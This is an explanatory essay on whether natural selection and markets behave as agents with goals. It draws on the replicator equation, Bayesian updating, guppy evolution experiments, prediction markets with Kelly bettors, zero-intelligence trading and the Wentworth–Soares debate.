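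$$x_i'=x_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f},\qquad \bar f=\sum_j x_j f_j,$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean fitness of the population. This is the *replicator equation*. Suppose two types are equally common, and their fitnesses are 1.1 and 1.0. Mean fitness is 1.05, so the share of the fitter type rises from 0.5 to $0.5\times1.1/1.05\approx0.524$. After 50 generations it is 0.99.

### Shares as probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. Suppose someone picks at random between two coins, one that lands heads 55% of the time and one that lands heads 50% of the time. After one toss that lands heads, the probability that it is the 55% coin is $0.5\times0.55/0.525\approx0.524$. After 50 heads in a row, it is 0.99.

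*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) matches the replicator equation to Bayes' rule term by term. A type's share corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness to the likelihood, which is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence. Mean fitness corresponds to the overall probability of the evidence, and the new share to the posterior probability. Fitness, unlike likelihood, can exceed 1, but only the ratios matter, so the coins' 0.55 and 0.50 are the two fitnesses divided by 2. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* extends the match to mutation, which corresponds to the step in which someone tracking a moving target allows for its movement since the last observation. Without mutation, a type whose share has reached zero never returns, just as a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero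 stays at zero whatever the evidence.

Campbell (2016) argues in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* that any process involving a Bayesian update is, by definition, a process of Bayesian inference. Since natural selection involves such an update, he concludes that it is a process of inference and that inference is not confined to human minds. Under the belief interpretation, a population would be a reasoner whose beliefs are the proportions of the types within it.

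However, the definition is too broad. Suppose a lump of metal contains equal numbers of atoms of two radioactive isotopes, and 99% of the first and 90% of the second survive each year. The ratio is again 1.1, so the first isotope's share is 0.524 after one year and 0.99 after 50. An observer could infer from the shares which isotope is more stable, but it would be odd to say that the lump had inferred it.

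The match with Bayesian updating also fails when a type's fitness depends on how common it is. Some scale-eating fish in Lake Tanganyika have mouths that bend left and others have mouths that bend right, and each kind attacks a different flank of its prey. The prey guard the flank that is attacked more, so the rarer kind eats better. In a simplified model, left-mouthed fish have fitness $1.5-x$ when their share is $x$, and right-mouthed fish always have fitness 1. A 10% share of left-mouthed fish then rises to 13% in the next generation, while a 90% share falls to 84%. If this were Bayesian updating, the same observation would be evidence for "left" to a reasoner who thought it unlikely and evidence against "left" to one who thought it likely. Bayes' rule does not allow this, because the likelihood would depend on the prior.

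Harper therefore describes Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation, as do *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) and Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009). Shalizi, who found the match independently, calls Bayesian updating an especially simple case because its "fitnesses" may vary at random but never depend on the shares. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* calls the two equations equivalent, which is true only when fitnesses don't depend on the shares. Every Bayesian update has the form of a step of selection, but Campbell's conclusion requires the converse.

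A looser Bayesian reading covers some of the remaining cases. For two-player games, Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, treat each strategy as a hypothesis about what the opponent will do, and its payoff as the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave to the opponent's actual move. Fitness can then depend on what others do, because their moves are the evidence. But the reading fails if one strategy does better than another against every possible move. The better strategy would have to give every move a higher probability than the other does, which is impossible because each hypothesis's probabilities add up to 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also study a different payoff rule, based on the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities, for which a Bayesian reading always exists. Under that rule,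 the strategy that is better against every move dies out, so the rule cannot represent ordinary selection.

### What selection maximises

If natural selection has a goal, the obvious candidate is fitness. In the example with two types, mean fitness rises from 1.05 to almost 1.1 in 50 generations, but this rise depends on the types breeding true and their fitnesses staying constant.

People carry two copies of the gene for part of haemoglobin, one from each parent. One copy of the sickle-cell variant, S, protects against malaria, but two copies cause a severe illness. Suppose people with no, one and two copies of S have fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.2. While S is rare, almost everyone who has it has a single copy, so it spreads. As it becomes more common, more children inherit two copies, and it stops spreading when it makes up one ninth of all copies of the gene. The two variants then do equally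 well on average, and mean fitness stays at 0.91.

If everyone had exactly one copy, mean fitness would be 1, but such a population could last for only one generation. A quarter of its children would have no copies and a quarter would have two, so their mean fitness would be only 0.775. Growers can avoid this problem by propagating plants from cuttings, which have the same genes as their parent. With random mating, no share of S can produce a mean fitness above 0.91, so selection has reached a maximum here, but only among the populations that this way of inheriting genes allows. Even that is not guaranteed when fitness depends on two genes that sexual reproduction keeps reshuffling, because mean fitness can then fall, as the statistician Patrick Moran showed in 1964.

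Selection can also make a whole population worse off even without sexual reproduction. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, inherit their move from a single parent, and leave as many offspring as their payoff. If a share $x$ of them cooperate, cooperators get $3x$ on average and defectors get $1+4x$, which is always more. In a population that starts with 99% cooperators, fewer than 1% cooperate after 13 generations. The mean payoff falls in every generation, from almost 3 to just over 1.

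Paul Turner and Lin Chao reported a real case in 1999. They grew a bacteria-infecting virus in crowded conditions, where several viruses shared each cell. A variant evolved that did better than its ancestor when the two shared a cell, but a population consisting only of the variant grew about 83% as well as a population of the ancestor. The outcome depends on which individuals interact. If the animals in the prisoner's dilemma met only copies of themselves, cooperators would get 3 and defectors 1, and selection would raise the mean payoff towards 3.

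These examples seem to contradict the fundamental theorem of natural selection. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated in 1930 that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance is never negative, many biologists concluded that mean fitness cannot fall. George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher meant only the change that selection causes directly by altering how common each gene is, with each gene's effect on fitness held at its present value. Fisher counted everything else as a change in the environment, including changes in the other genes that a gene competes or combines with.

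The prisoner's dilemma shows the two parts separately. When half the animals cooperate, cooperators get 1.5, defectors get 3, and the mean is 2.25. In this model the direct effect of selection is the variance divided by the mean, $0.5625/2.25=0.25$. In the next generation only a third of the animals cooperate, and at the old payoffs the mean would have risen by 0.25, to 2.5. But everyone now meets more defectors, which lowers the mean by 0.61, to 1.89. On Price's reading, Fisher's theorem is correct and compatible with a population whose mean payoff falls every generation.

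The theorem also holds for the lump of metal, whose average yearly survival rate rises by the variance in survival divided by the mean. Harper notes more generally that results of this kind are mathematical facts that happen to describe evolution, not facts about natural selection itself.

In a programme called *formal Darwinism*, the biologist Alan Grafen treats an organism as if it were choosing a phenotype (its body and behaviour) from a set of possible ones to maximise some measure of fitness. He then links this picture to changes in gene frequencies by proving that every organism has the best possible phenotype if and only if selection changes nothing and no other phenotype in the set could spread. Where relatives interact, the measure has to be *inclusive fitness*, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related.

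Grafen's links describe populations that selection could not change further even if new mutations occurred, but they don't imply that any population will reach that state. In the malaria example, the shares have stopped changing although about 80% of people have less than the highest fitness. This is consistent with his results, because a mutation that gave protection without illness could still spread, though such a mutation may never occur. The philosopher Samir Okasha discusses both Fisher and Grafen in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to Robert Wilson's review, Okasha concludes that theory does not justify a general claim that natural selection maximises fitness, so anyone who expects organisms to be well adapted has to justify this "on empirical rather than theoretical grounds".

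Some populations do have a quantity that selection reliably reduces. Suppose there is an *evolutionarily stable state* $\hat x$, a mix of types that does better than any nearby mix $x$ in the conditions that $x$ creates. Harper proves that for a population near a stable state that includes every type, the quantity

$$D(\hat x\,\|\,x)=\sum_i \hat x_i\ln\frac{\hat x_i}{x_i}$$

falls with every generation. For the scale-eating fish, the stable state is half left-mouthed and half right-mouthed. When the left-mouthed share rises from 10% to 13%, $D$ falls from 0.51 to 0.38. Such a population passes the convergence test, with the stable state as its target. But $D$ is a measure of how far the population is from the state it is approaching, so calling its reduction a goal adds nothing to the statement that the population converges. Other populations have no stable state to approach. Among side-blotched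 lizards in California there are three kinds of male, each of which does well against one of the others and badly against the third, and their shares rise and fall in a cycle that takes several years.

### Guppies in a new stream

The adaptation test depends on what happens when the consequences of a trait change, not on whether a system maximises anything. Biologists have made such changes in the wild.

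In 1976 John Endler took 200 guppies from a part of the Aripo River in Trinidad where a large cichlid preyed on them. He released them in a tributary that had no guppies and only one predator, a small killifish that mainly eats young guppies. According to a standard argument in evolutionary theory, animals that are likely to be eaten soon after they mature should breed early, while animals in safer places can afford to grow first. After 11 years, David Reznick, Heather Bryga and Endler compared guppies from the two places. They bred both groups for two generations in the same laboratory conditions, so that any remaining differences would be genetic. Males from the tributary matured at 58 days, compared with 48 for males from the original site, and were larger at maturity. Females from the tributary also matured later and had fewer, larger young in their first brood. In their 1990 paper, they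 estimated that these changes had taken 30 to 60 generations. A 1997 paper put the figure at about 18.

Kenton and colleagues do not apply their test to evolution, but it fits this experiment well. Let $D$ be the age at which a fish matures, and $U$ the number of offspring it leaves. The policy $\tilde D$ is the mix of genotypes in the population, which determines how likely a fish is to mature at each age. The mechanism $\tilde U$ determines how many offspring a fish leaves if it matures at a given age. Endler changed $\tilde U$ by moving the fish, and $\tilde D$ changed as a result. In a one-generation model, nothing is downstream of $U$, so the arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ meets the first condition for a terminal edge.

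The second condition requires that the response stop when $D$ no longer affects $U$. Nobody removed that effect in the tributary, but geneticists have done something very similar with fruit flies by letting each pair contribute exactly one son and one daughter to the next generation. If every guppy left two surviving offspring regardless of when it matured, the shares of genotypes for early and late maturity would change only through chance and mutation. The same would be true if every guppy left four. The second condition therefore also holds, and the test classifies age at maturity as a decision and number of offspring as its utility.

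No single guppy has to change its rule for this to happen. A guppy born to mature at 48 days does not adapt by itself, just as a thermostat does not adapt when someone replaces its heater with a cooler. Only the guppy *together with its creation process* adapts. Including the creation process is more informative here than it was for the thermostat, whose designers are agents themselves. A guppy's creation process consists of inheritance, mutation, births and deaths, so it contains no other agent that one could credit with the result.

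The river delta that moved between two channels met the same two conditions, but only one thing about it could respond, while the guppies changed in several ways. Endler had moved the guppies to study their colours, and within two years the males in the tributary had more and larger spots. Bright males attract females but also predators, so spots are less dangerous where there are fewer predators. The adaptation test does not measure how many things about a system respond, but this difference of degree may be why people find the guppies a better candidate than the delta.

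The experiment leaves some doubt about which consequences mattered. Moving the fish changed more than their predators, because guppies in streams with fewer predators tend to be more crowded and have less food each. The move was therefore not a mechanism intervention, which changes one arrow in a causal diagram at a time. The original explanation also assumed that the cichlid ate mostly adults, but when Reznick and others later marked and recaptured guppies, they found that fish of all sizes died at higher rates at sites with many predators. The prediction about maturity was correct even though at least part of the reasoning behind it was wrong.

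### Responses that selection does not make

Suppose a waterfall is about to collapse, which will let the cichlid swim up into the tributary. A fish farmer who heard about this could start breeding guppies that mature early. In the tributary, the cichlid will not change how common any genotype is until it arrives and eats some of the fish.

This does not make selection fail the adaptation test as Kenton and colleagues define it, because a system may adjust by trial and error, as their mouse does. The firm in another of their examples can change its prices before it loses a sale, if it hears that its customers have become more sensitive to price. Either route satisfies the test, as long as the policy responds in the end. A positive result therefore doesn't show whether a system can prepare for something it has never encountered.

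Selection does, however, violate the assumption in their correctness proof that every agent plays a *best response* to mechanism interventions, meaning the policy with the highest expected utility given how everything else now works. The malaria example violates it if the population is the agent and mean fitness is its utility, because sexual reproduction cannot maintain the best arrangement. More often, the best response is missing because no member of the population has the genes for it and no short series of useful mutations leads to them. In a giraffe, for example, the nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up. It follows the route it had in fish-like ancestors without necks, and each small lengthening of the neck made the loop slightly longer without making a new route available.

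Without this assumption, the procedure can give wrong results in both directions. In the proof, the experimenter identifies a decision by reversing its relation to the utility, after which the agent is sure to switch policies. A population of genetically identical guppies would not switch, at least until a suitable mutation occurred, so the test would detect no agent, although it would detect one if the population in the same stream were varied. The result for natural selection therefore depends partly on what variation is available.

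Whether selection produces a best response also depends on whether we consider each animal or the whole population. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population ends with everyone defecting. This is each animal's best response to the others, since cooperating with a defector gives a payoff of 0 instead of 1. For the population as a whole, it is worse than everyone cooperating. The goal-directedness score agrees with this if we treat each animal's move as a decision. A population that always defects scores 0.69 for the utility "this animal's payoff". It also scores 0.69 for "the payoff if all animals make this move", but that score is negative if we keep track of signs, as it is for the mouse that always runs away from the cheese.

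### Organisms and "mother nature"

Okasha uses the term *agential thinking* for describing evolved things as having interests and strategies, as biologists sometimes do, and he distinguishes two types. Type 1 treats the products of selection, usually organisms, as agents. A biologist might say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself, as if its goal were to survive and spines were its strategy. Type 2 treats selection itself as the agent, as when people say that mother nature chose the spines. According to Wilson, Okasha finds type 1 largely justified and thinks type 2 often leads to confusion.

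For type 1 thinking to work, an organism needs what Okasha calls *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its own fitness. A single plant can lack this unity. Plants inherit mitochondria, cell structures with their own genes, mostly through seeds rather than pollen. In some species, mitochondrial genes cause male sterility, which leaves the plant unable to produce pollen. This does nothing for the plant's fitness, but it benefits the mitochondrial genes because the plant can put more resources into its seeds. Okasha would say that male sterility is a goal of these genes and not of the plant.

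Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can settle such questions. A strict standard of unity would exclude almost every organism, since most contain some genes that spread at the expense of the rest, while a loose one would no longer require anyone to treat the gene, rather than the organism, as the agent. His example is the red fire ant. Workers that have two different variants of a gene called *Gp-9* kill queens that have two copies of one of those variants. A biologist can describe this as the other variant eliminating its rival, or equally as workers recognising and killing certain queens, without mentioning the gene. Wilson also points out that people often want conflicting things and still count as agents. If unity comes in degrees, biologists can use Okasha's condition to judge where thinking in terms of goals is likely to work well, but it is unlikely to pick out a single correct agent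 in every case.

The case against type 2 is stronger, because it has led to false predictions. In the mid-twentieth century, some biologists expected animals to limit their own breeding so that their species would not run out of food. But even when groups are selected for small size, the result can be far from what a sensible planner would choose. In the 1970s Michael Wade bred flour beetles, generation after generation, from groups that had few adults. The groups became smaller, but much of the decline came from beetles eating one another's eggs and young rather than from laying fewer eggs.

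The evolving population passes the adaptation test and the individual guppy does not, but this does not contradict Okasha. The utility that the test identifies is the number of offspring an individual leaves, which is a reason to describe a trait as serving the organism that has it. This is type 1 thinking. It does not support the idea that selection has a purpose for the population or the species, and in the prisoner's dilemma, assuming such a purpose would lead one to predict the opposite of what happens.

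### Search without foresight

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski proposes that people use the word "optimization" for two different things. A *selection process* tries options, receives feedback on how good each one is, and delivers the best it has found. A *control process*, such as a missile following an aircraft, gets only one attempt. It cannot undo a move, and each move affects the result and which moves are possible later. Demski has no formal definition of either and presents them as clusters of typical features.

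Demski regards evolution as obviously a selection process, but it fits his description of selection badly in two ways. First, as he observes, a typical search can make many terrible attempts without harm because only the final result matters. In evolution every attempt is a living thing, and a population that does badly enough for a few generations dies out before it can find anything better. In this respect evolution resembles control. Second, his list of features includes that the quality of an option does not depend on earlier choices. He mentions searches that violate this as a theoretical curiosity, but evolution violates it whenever fitness depends on each type's share of the population. For example, each generation of defectors changes how well the next generation of defectors will do. The match with Bayes' rule breaks down under the same condition, since a Bayesian's growing confidence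 does not change the evidence.

Selection can build controllers, as Demski notes. A guppy can sense a predator and swim away within a second, but the process that produced the guppy needs generations to respond. This is why Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a series of essays from 2007, warned against attributing the abilities of organisms to evolution. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* uses standard results from population genetics to show how slow and wasteful evolution is. A new mutation that raises fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading, and otherwise disappears by chance while it is still rare. Such a mutation therefore has to arise about 17 times, on average, before it spreads, whereas an engineer can use an equally good idea the first time. Spreading through a population of 100,000 then takes about $2\ln(100{,}000)/0.03\approx770$ generations.

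Yudkowsky's main objection is that evolution cannot look ahead. If part B of an organ is useful only when part A is present, B will not spread until A is common, and A will become common only if it is useful by itself or spreads by chance. A human designer, by contrast, can make A today because B will be ready next month. Yudkowsky also argues that organisms carry out behaviours that raised their ancestors' fitness rather than pursuing the fitness of their genes. People, for example, still eat sweet things now that sugar is cheap and harmful. Writers on AI alignment have used this mismatch between behaviour and fitness as a model of what training might do to an AI system.

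Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry put the opposite emphasis in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), arguing that evolution can improve its own ability to adapt in the same way as some learning algorithms. Evolution acts on traits and on the network of genes that controls how an embryo develops. This network determines which traits tend to change together. Suppose an animal's environment alternates between favouring long legs and favouring short ones. A gene network that links the lengths of the front and back legs has an advantage whenever conditions change, because a single mutation can then lengthen or shorten all four. After many alternations, the gene network stores a regularity in the animal's past environments, much as a neural network strengthens the connections between units that are often active together.

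Their comparison goes further than the match with Bayes' rule because it covers which new variants are likely to appear, as well as how the shares of existing ones change. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* pursues the same unification in the other direction, exploring whether patterns of brain activity might copy themselves, vary and undergo selection while a person works on a problem. A Darwinian process requires only these features, so it could run on neurons as well as on DNA.

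Watson and Szathmáry's argument answers part of Yudkowsky's. A population whose developmental network has stored the right regularity can respond quickly to conditions none of its ancestors met, provided the new conditions resemble the old ones in the relevant way. A network that links the lengths of the front and back legs still helps if the next environment favours longer legs than any before. If the environment favours long front legs and short back ones, as it might for an animal that starts to dig, the link is an obstacle that the population has to lose before it can adapt. The population cannot detect this in advance, because its network changes only through the survival and reproduction of animals that already have a different one.

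## Markets

A market consists of people who plan ahead and pursue their own goals, whereas an evolving population of guppies contains no agent that could be credited with the population's adaptation. The open question is whether the market is also an agent, with its own goal, as newspapers imply when they report that the markets want lower interest rates.

Testing whether a market is an agent first requires specifying its actions, observations and goal. The usual candidate for its action is the price, since purchases are already the actions of individual buyers. In a large market, no single trader sets the price, but every trader responds to it. The market's observations would be the orders to buy and sell. Its goal is harder to identify. It might be to match supply with demand, to get goods to the people who value them most or, in a betting market, to predict events accurately.

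The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known argument for giving prices this role. In a 1945 essay, he asked how a society can use knowledge that is spread among many people, each of whom knows only about local conditions. Suppose a tin mine closes. People who use tin don't need to know about the closure, only that tin now costs more. They use less of it or switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes, so the people who use those economise too.

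Hayek's argument against central planning doesn't require the market to have a goal. He later stressed that a market, unlike a household or a firm, serves no single set of ends. The stronger claims about markets come from mathematical economics.

### A sum that the market maximises

Suppose that Ann and Ben each own 50 apples and 50 nuts. Ann always spends three quarters of her wealth on apples and the rest on nuts, and Ben does the reverse. Utility functions that give these tastes are

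$$u_A=\tfrac34\ln a+\tfrac14\ln n,\qquad u_B=\tfrac14\ln a+\tfrac34\ln n,$$

where $a$ and $n$ are the apples and nuts that the person ends up with. If an apple costs one nut, Ann wants 75 apples and 25 nuts, and Ben wants 25 apples and 75 nuts. Together they want exactly the 100 apples and 100 nuts that exist. This is a *competitive equilibrium*: at the going prices everyone buys what suits them best, and supply equals demand.

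In 1960 Takashi Negishi proved that, under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. Each trader's weight is 1 divided by the utility they would get from one more unit of wealth. Ann's and Ben's weights are proportional to their wealth, so the two weights are equal. Moving an apple from Ben to Ann would add about $0.75/75=0.01$ to her utility and take about $0.25/25=0.01$ from his. The same is true of a nut, so no small transfer raises the sum.

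Ann and Ben each pursue their own interests, and the goods end up where a planner maximising this sum would have put them. This is weak evidence of a goal, because Negishi's weights come from the equilibrium itself. With ordinary utility functions like these, *any* efficient division of the goods, meaning one where neither person can be made better off without making the other worse off, maximises such a sum for some choice of weights. The theorem therefore adds little to the statement that the outcome is efficient, unless something else determines the weights.

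### A market that updates its beliefs

The case for treating a market as a single believer is stronger than the case for treating it as having a single goal. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies markets in which people bet on an event by trading tickets that pay 1 if it happens and nothing otherwise. The traders follow the *Kelly rule*, staking the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest over a long series of bets, which is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. A trader who thinks the event has probability $p$ stakes the fraction $(p-p_m)/(1-p_m)$ on it if the ticket price $p_m$ is below $p$, and the fraction $(p_m-p)/p_m$ against it if $p_m$ is above $p$.

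Suppose that Ann and Ben bet every week on whether it will rain on Saturday. Ann thinks that the chance is always 0.8, and Ben thinks that it is always 0.4. They bet in baskets of one apple and one nut, and each starts with 50 baskets. At a price of 0.6, Ann stakes half of her wealth, 25 baskets, and Ben stakes a third of his, 16.7 baskets. The pot of 41.7 is exactly enough to pay whichever of them wins, so 0.6 is the equilibrium price. In general, Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the price is the average belief weighted by wealth:

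$$p_m=\sum_i w_i\,p_i=0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4=0.6,$$

where $w_i$ is trader $i$'s share of the total wealth.

If it rains, Ann has 66.7 baskets and Ben has 33.3, so the next price is $\tfrac23\times0.8+\tfrac13\times0.4\approx0.67$. If a single observer starts out thinking that Ann and Ben are equally likely to be right, then after one rainy Saturday Bayes' rule gives a probability of $0.5\times0.8/0.6=\tfrac23$ that Ann is right, and the observer also puts the chance of rain next week at 0.67. Wealth here corresponds to population share in the match between Bayes' rule and the replicator equation, and the match holds because the traders' beliefs don't depend on how rich they are.

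The price also predicts well when neither trader is right. Beygelzimer and colleagues score each forecast by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over any series of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses, the market's total loss exceeds that of any trader by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$, where $w_i$ is that trader's initial share. With Ann and Ben, the market's total loss can never exceed that of the better trader by more than 0.69, however many weeks they bet.

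In a simulation, 100 traders each had a fixed, randomly drawn belief about the probability of an event. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, traders whose beliefs were near two thirds held most of the wealth, and the distribution of wealth matched the one that Bayes' rule prescribes. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe the market as having a "composite agent" that updates correctly although the individual traders never change their beliefs.

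This result depends on how people bet. If Ann and Ben wanted only to maximise their expected winnings, each would stake everything. Ben would lose all his money on the first rainy Saturday, and the price would jump to 0.8 and stay there. If traders bet more cautiously than the Kelly rule prescribes, older outcomes have less influence on the price. With 100 traders who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile and followed an average of past outcomes that gave more weight to recent ones.

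### The goal moves with the wealth

The transfers of wealth that let the betting market learn also change what it maximises. After the rainy Saturday, Ann's wealth gives her two thirds of the weight in Negishi's sum. Since she likes apples, the price of an apple rises from 1 nut to 1.4. If the Saturday had been dry, her share would have fallen to a quarter and the price to 0.6. There are 100 apples and 100 nuts in every case. An outsider who offers to swap apples for nuts one for one can sell apples to the pair after rain and buy apples from them after a dry day. A single consumer with fixed tastes and the same goods would not switch between buying and selling apples.

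Even if everyone's property is held fixed, total demand may not respond to prices as a single consumer's demand would. Suppose Ann owns 100 apples and wants to eat three apples with every nut, and Ben owns 100 nuts and wants three nuts with every apple. Neither has any use for other proportions. If apples and nuts have the same price, Ann wants 75 apples and Ben wants 25, so demand equals supply. If an apple costs 2 nuts, Ann is richer and wants 85.7 apples, while Ben wants 20. Total demand for apples rises to 105.7, although apples have become more expensive.

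No consistent consumer could make the choices these two make together. When an apple costs 2 nuts, they could afford 100 apples and 100 nuts, but they choose 105.7 apples and 88.6 nuts. When an apple costs 1 nut, they could afford 105.7 apples and 88.6 nuts with something to spare, but they choose 100 of each. If one person made both choices, she would prefer each bundle to the other.

In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that a group of perfectly consistent consumers can produce almost any pattern of total demand. The pattern can be any smooth rule that gives, for each set of prices, how much of each good the market demands beyond what it already has, provided the rule meets two conditions. Doubling all prices must change nothing, and the purchases must cost exactly as much as the sales bring in. The result holds as long as no price gets too close to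 zero, and it requires no more consumers than there are goods.

In 1992 the economist Alan Kirman used this theorem to attack the common practice of modelling a whole economy as one "representative" consumer. He pointed out that even where such a consumer exists, it can prefer one situation to another when every actual person prefers the reverse. The theorem has exceptions. If everyone would spend an extra pound in the same way, shifting wealth between them doesn't change total demand, which matches that of a single consumer. Demand in real groups may also be more regular than in the theorem's worst cases, but that regularity would depend on how tastes and property are distributed, and one would have to establish it for each market.

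### Efficiency without anyone trying

Even if a market isn't a consistent consumer, its efficiency might be evidence that something in it aims at a good outcome. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested how much of this efficiency depends on intelligent traders by replacing the traders with programs that make random offers.

*The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) traces the idea to a course on computerised trading. Six buyers and six sellers, mostly business students, first traded in a *double auction*, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices until a bid and an ask meet. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller had a private cost. Economic theory predicted a price between 82 and 86 dollars, and prices soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to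 trade for them and asked their teachers to enter one too.

Gode and Sunder's program was a single line of code. A buyer bids a random amount between zero and its value, and a seller asks a random amount between its cost and 200 dollars. These "zero-intelligence" traders have no memory and do not try to maximise anything. Yet a market of twelve of them achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same share as their students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this but found none.

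In a simplified auction, one unit is for sale, and it costs the seller nothing. One buyer values it at 100 and another at 50. Each bids a random amount up to their own valuation, and the higher bid wins. The second buyer wins a quarter of the time, and each win wastes 50, so the expected loss is 12.5% of the possible gain. If the second buyer valued the unit at 80, he would win 40% of the time, but each win would waste only 20, for a loss of 8%. If he valued it at 10, each win would waste 90, but he would win only 5% of the time, for a loss of 4.5%. Large losses are rare because a buyer who values the unit much less than the other can only make low bids.

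With very many rival buyers instead of one, the worst expected loss is 25%. Sunder also reports this bound, and says that letting sellers make offers too reduces the loss to 19%. He concludes that the rules of the market contain a kind of intelligence. Markets with human traders may therefore be efficient for reasons that have little to do with how clever the traders are.

Later work narrowed this conclusion. Gode and Sunder called their restriction on bids a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that a budget constraint stops people from bidding money they don't have, whereas this restriction stops a buyer from paying more than the good is worth to her. No exchange could enforce that, because only the buyer knows what the good is worth to her. The restriction is a minimal kind of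 rationality in the traders, a refusal to trade at a loss, and random traders without it do not reach efficient outcomes.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converge. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with the random traders and 1.70 with people. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that the random traders' average price can also differ considerably from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that the difference can be calculated in advance.

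*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) attributes the apparent convergence of the random traders' prices to the order in which traders leave the market. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade first. In one of the paper's examples, the first trade could take place at any price from 30 to 140, but if trades always follow that order, the sixth and last can take place only between 55 and 65, even if nobody learns. Brewer and colleagues removed this effect by immediately passing each used value or cost on to another participant, so that supply and demand never shrank. Prices still converged to the equilibrium when people traded, but not when the random traders did.

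Efficiency also depends on whether the auction cancels all outstanding offers after each trade. Gode and Sunder's market did this, which they mentioned as a simplification, so every trader could make a new random offer. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, ran 500 simulations with 200 random traders each. The market achieved 91% of the possible gains on average with cancellation, but only 50% without it, because each trader then had only one chance to make an offer. LiCalzi and colleagues also found that partial cancellation can be enough for high efficiency.

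Suitable trading rules, together with traders who refuse to trade at a loss, can produce a nearly efficient outcome even when nobody is seeking one. A market's efficiency is therefore weak evidence that it has a goal, or even that its traders pursue their own goals cleverly.

### Whether competent traders would merge into one agent

John Wentworth disagrees with Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about what markets would be like if their members were much more capable. An old argument holds that any system that others cannot exploit must act as if it had a utility function. Wentworth offers markets as a counterexample. In his view, outsiders cannot drain resources from a market, but its preferences depend on its history, so it has no utility function over the goods it contains.

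The first example of Ann and Ben, who spend fixed shares of their wealth on apples and nuts, can be used to check each step, though Wentworth and Soares used other examples. Suppose Ann and Ben start with 50 baskets each, with one apple and one nut in every basket, and one of them is given 50 more. If Ann receives the gift, an apple costs 1.4 nuts. If Ben receives it, an apple costs 0.71 nuts. The pair own 150 apples and 150 nuts either way, but their response to an outsider's offer depends on who received the gift, so Wentworth is right that it depends on history.

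He is also right that outsiders cannot drain resources from the pair, as long as the two accept only offers that leave neither of them worse off. After any number of such trades, each is at least as well off as at the start. If they had fewer apples and fewer nuts in total, they could have thrown goods away at the start without hurting anyone, so the original division would not have been efficient.

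But this protection fails if Ann and Ben also bet on the weather. After a rainy Saturday, an apple is worth 1.4 nuts to both of them, so either will buy one from an outsider for 1.3. If the next Saturday is dry, Ann's share of the wealth falls to 0.4 and the price of an apple falls to 0.82 nuts, so either will sell the outsider an apple for 0.9. The outsider has then taken 0.4 nuts from the pair and given them nothing, though each trade and bet looked good to Ann and Ben when they accepted it. Wentworth's claim therefore also needs the condition that the traders don't bet against one another.

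Soares's first reply is that Wentworth is looking at the wrong outcomes. A market can have preferences about who owns what, so it can consistently treat a rich Ann differently from a rich Ben. Wentworth answers that such a market will turn down guaranteed gains. Suppose an outsider makes two offers. In the first, Ann gives up one apple and Ben receives three. In the second, the roles are reversed. Ann vetoes the first offer and Ben vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave each of them two apples better off.

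Soares says competent people would instead accept both offers. If only the offer that takes an apple from Ann were available, Ben could give her two of the three apples he gains, and each would end up one apple ahead. Wentworth pointed out that this assumes they can make side deals at prices other than the market's. Soares replied that people who care about resources would fight to set up ways of making such deals.

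Soares goes further and claims that they would collect the gains even if side payments were impossible. Suppose that a fair coin will decide which of the two offers arrives. If Ann and Ben agree beforehand to accept either, each can expect to gain $\tfrac12\times3-\tfrac12\times1=1$ apple. But if the coin lands against Ann, she would do better to refuse, and standard economic theory predicts that she will, unless someone can enforce the agreement. Soares thinks that the theory of rational choice behind this prediction is flawed, and that smarter agents would keep their word. Unlike the argument with side payments, this one therefore depends on a disputed claim about decision theory.

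The traders also have to agree on how to divide the gains. Their utility functions cannot determine the division, because multiplying Ann's utility by ten would change none of her choices but would make her gains count ten times as much in the sum of the traders' utilities. Soares accepts that the traders also need a shared idea of fairness.

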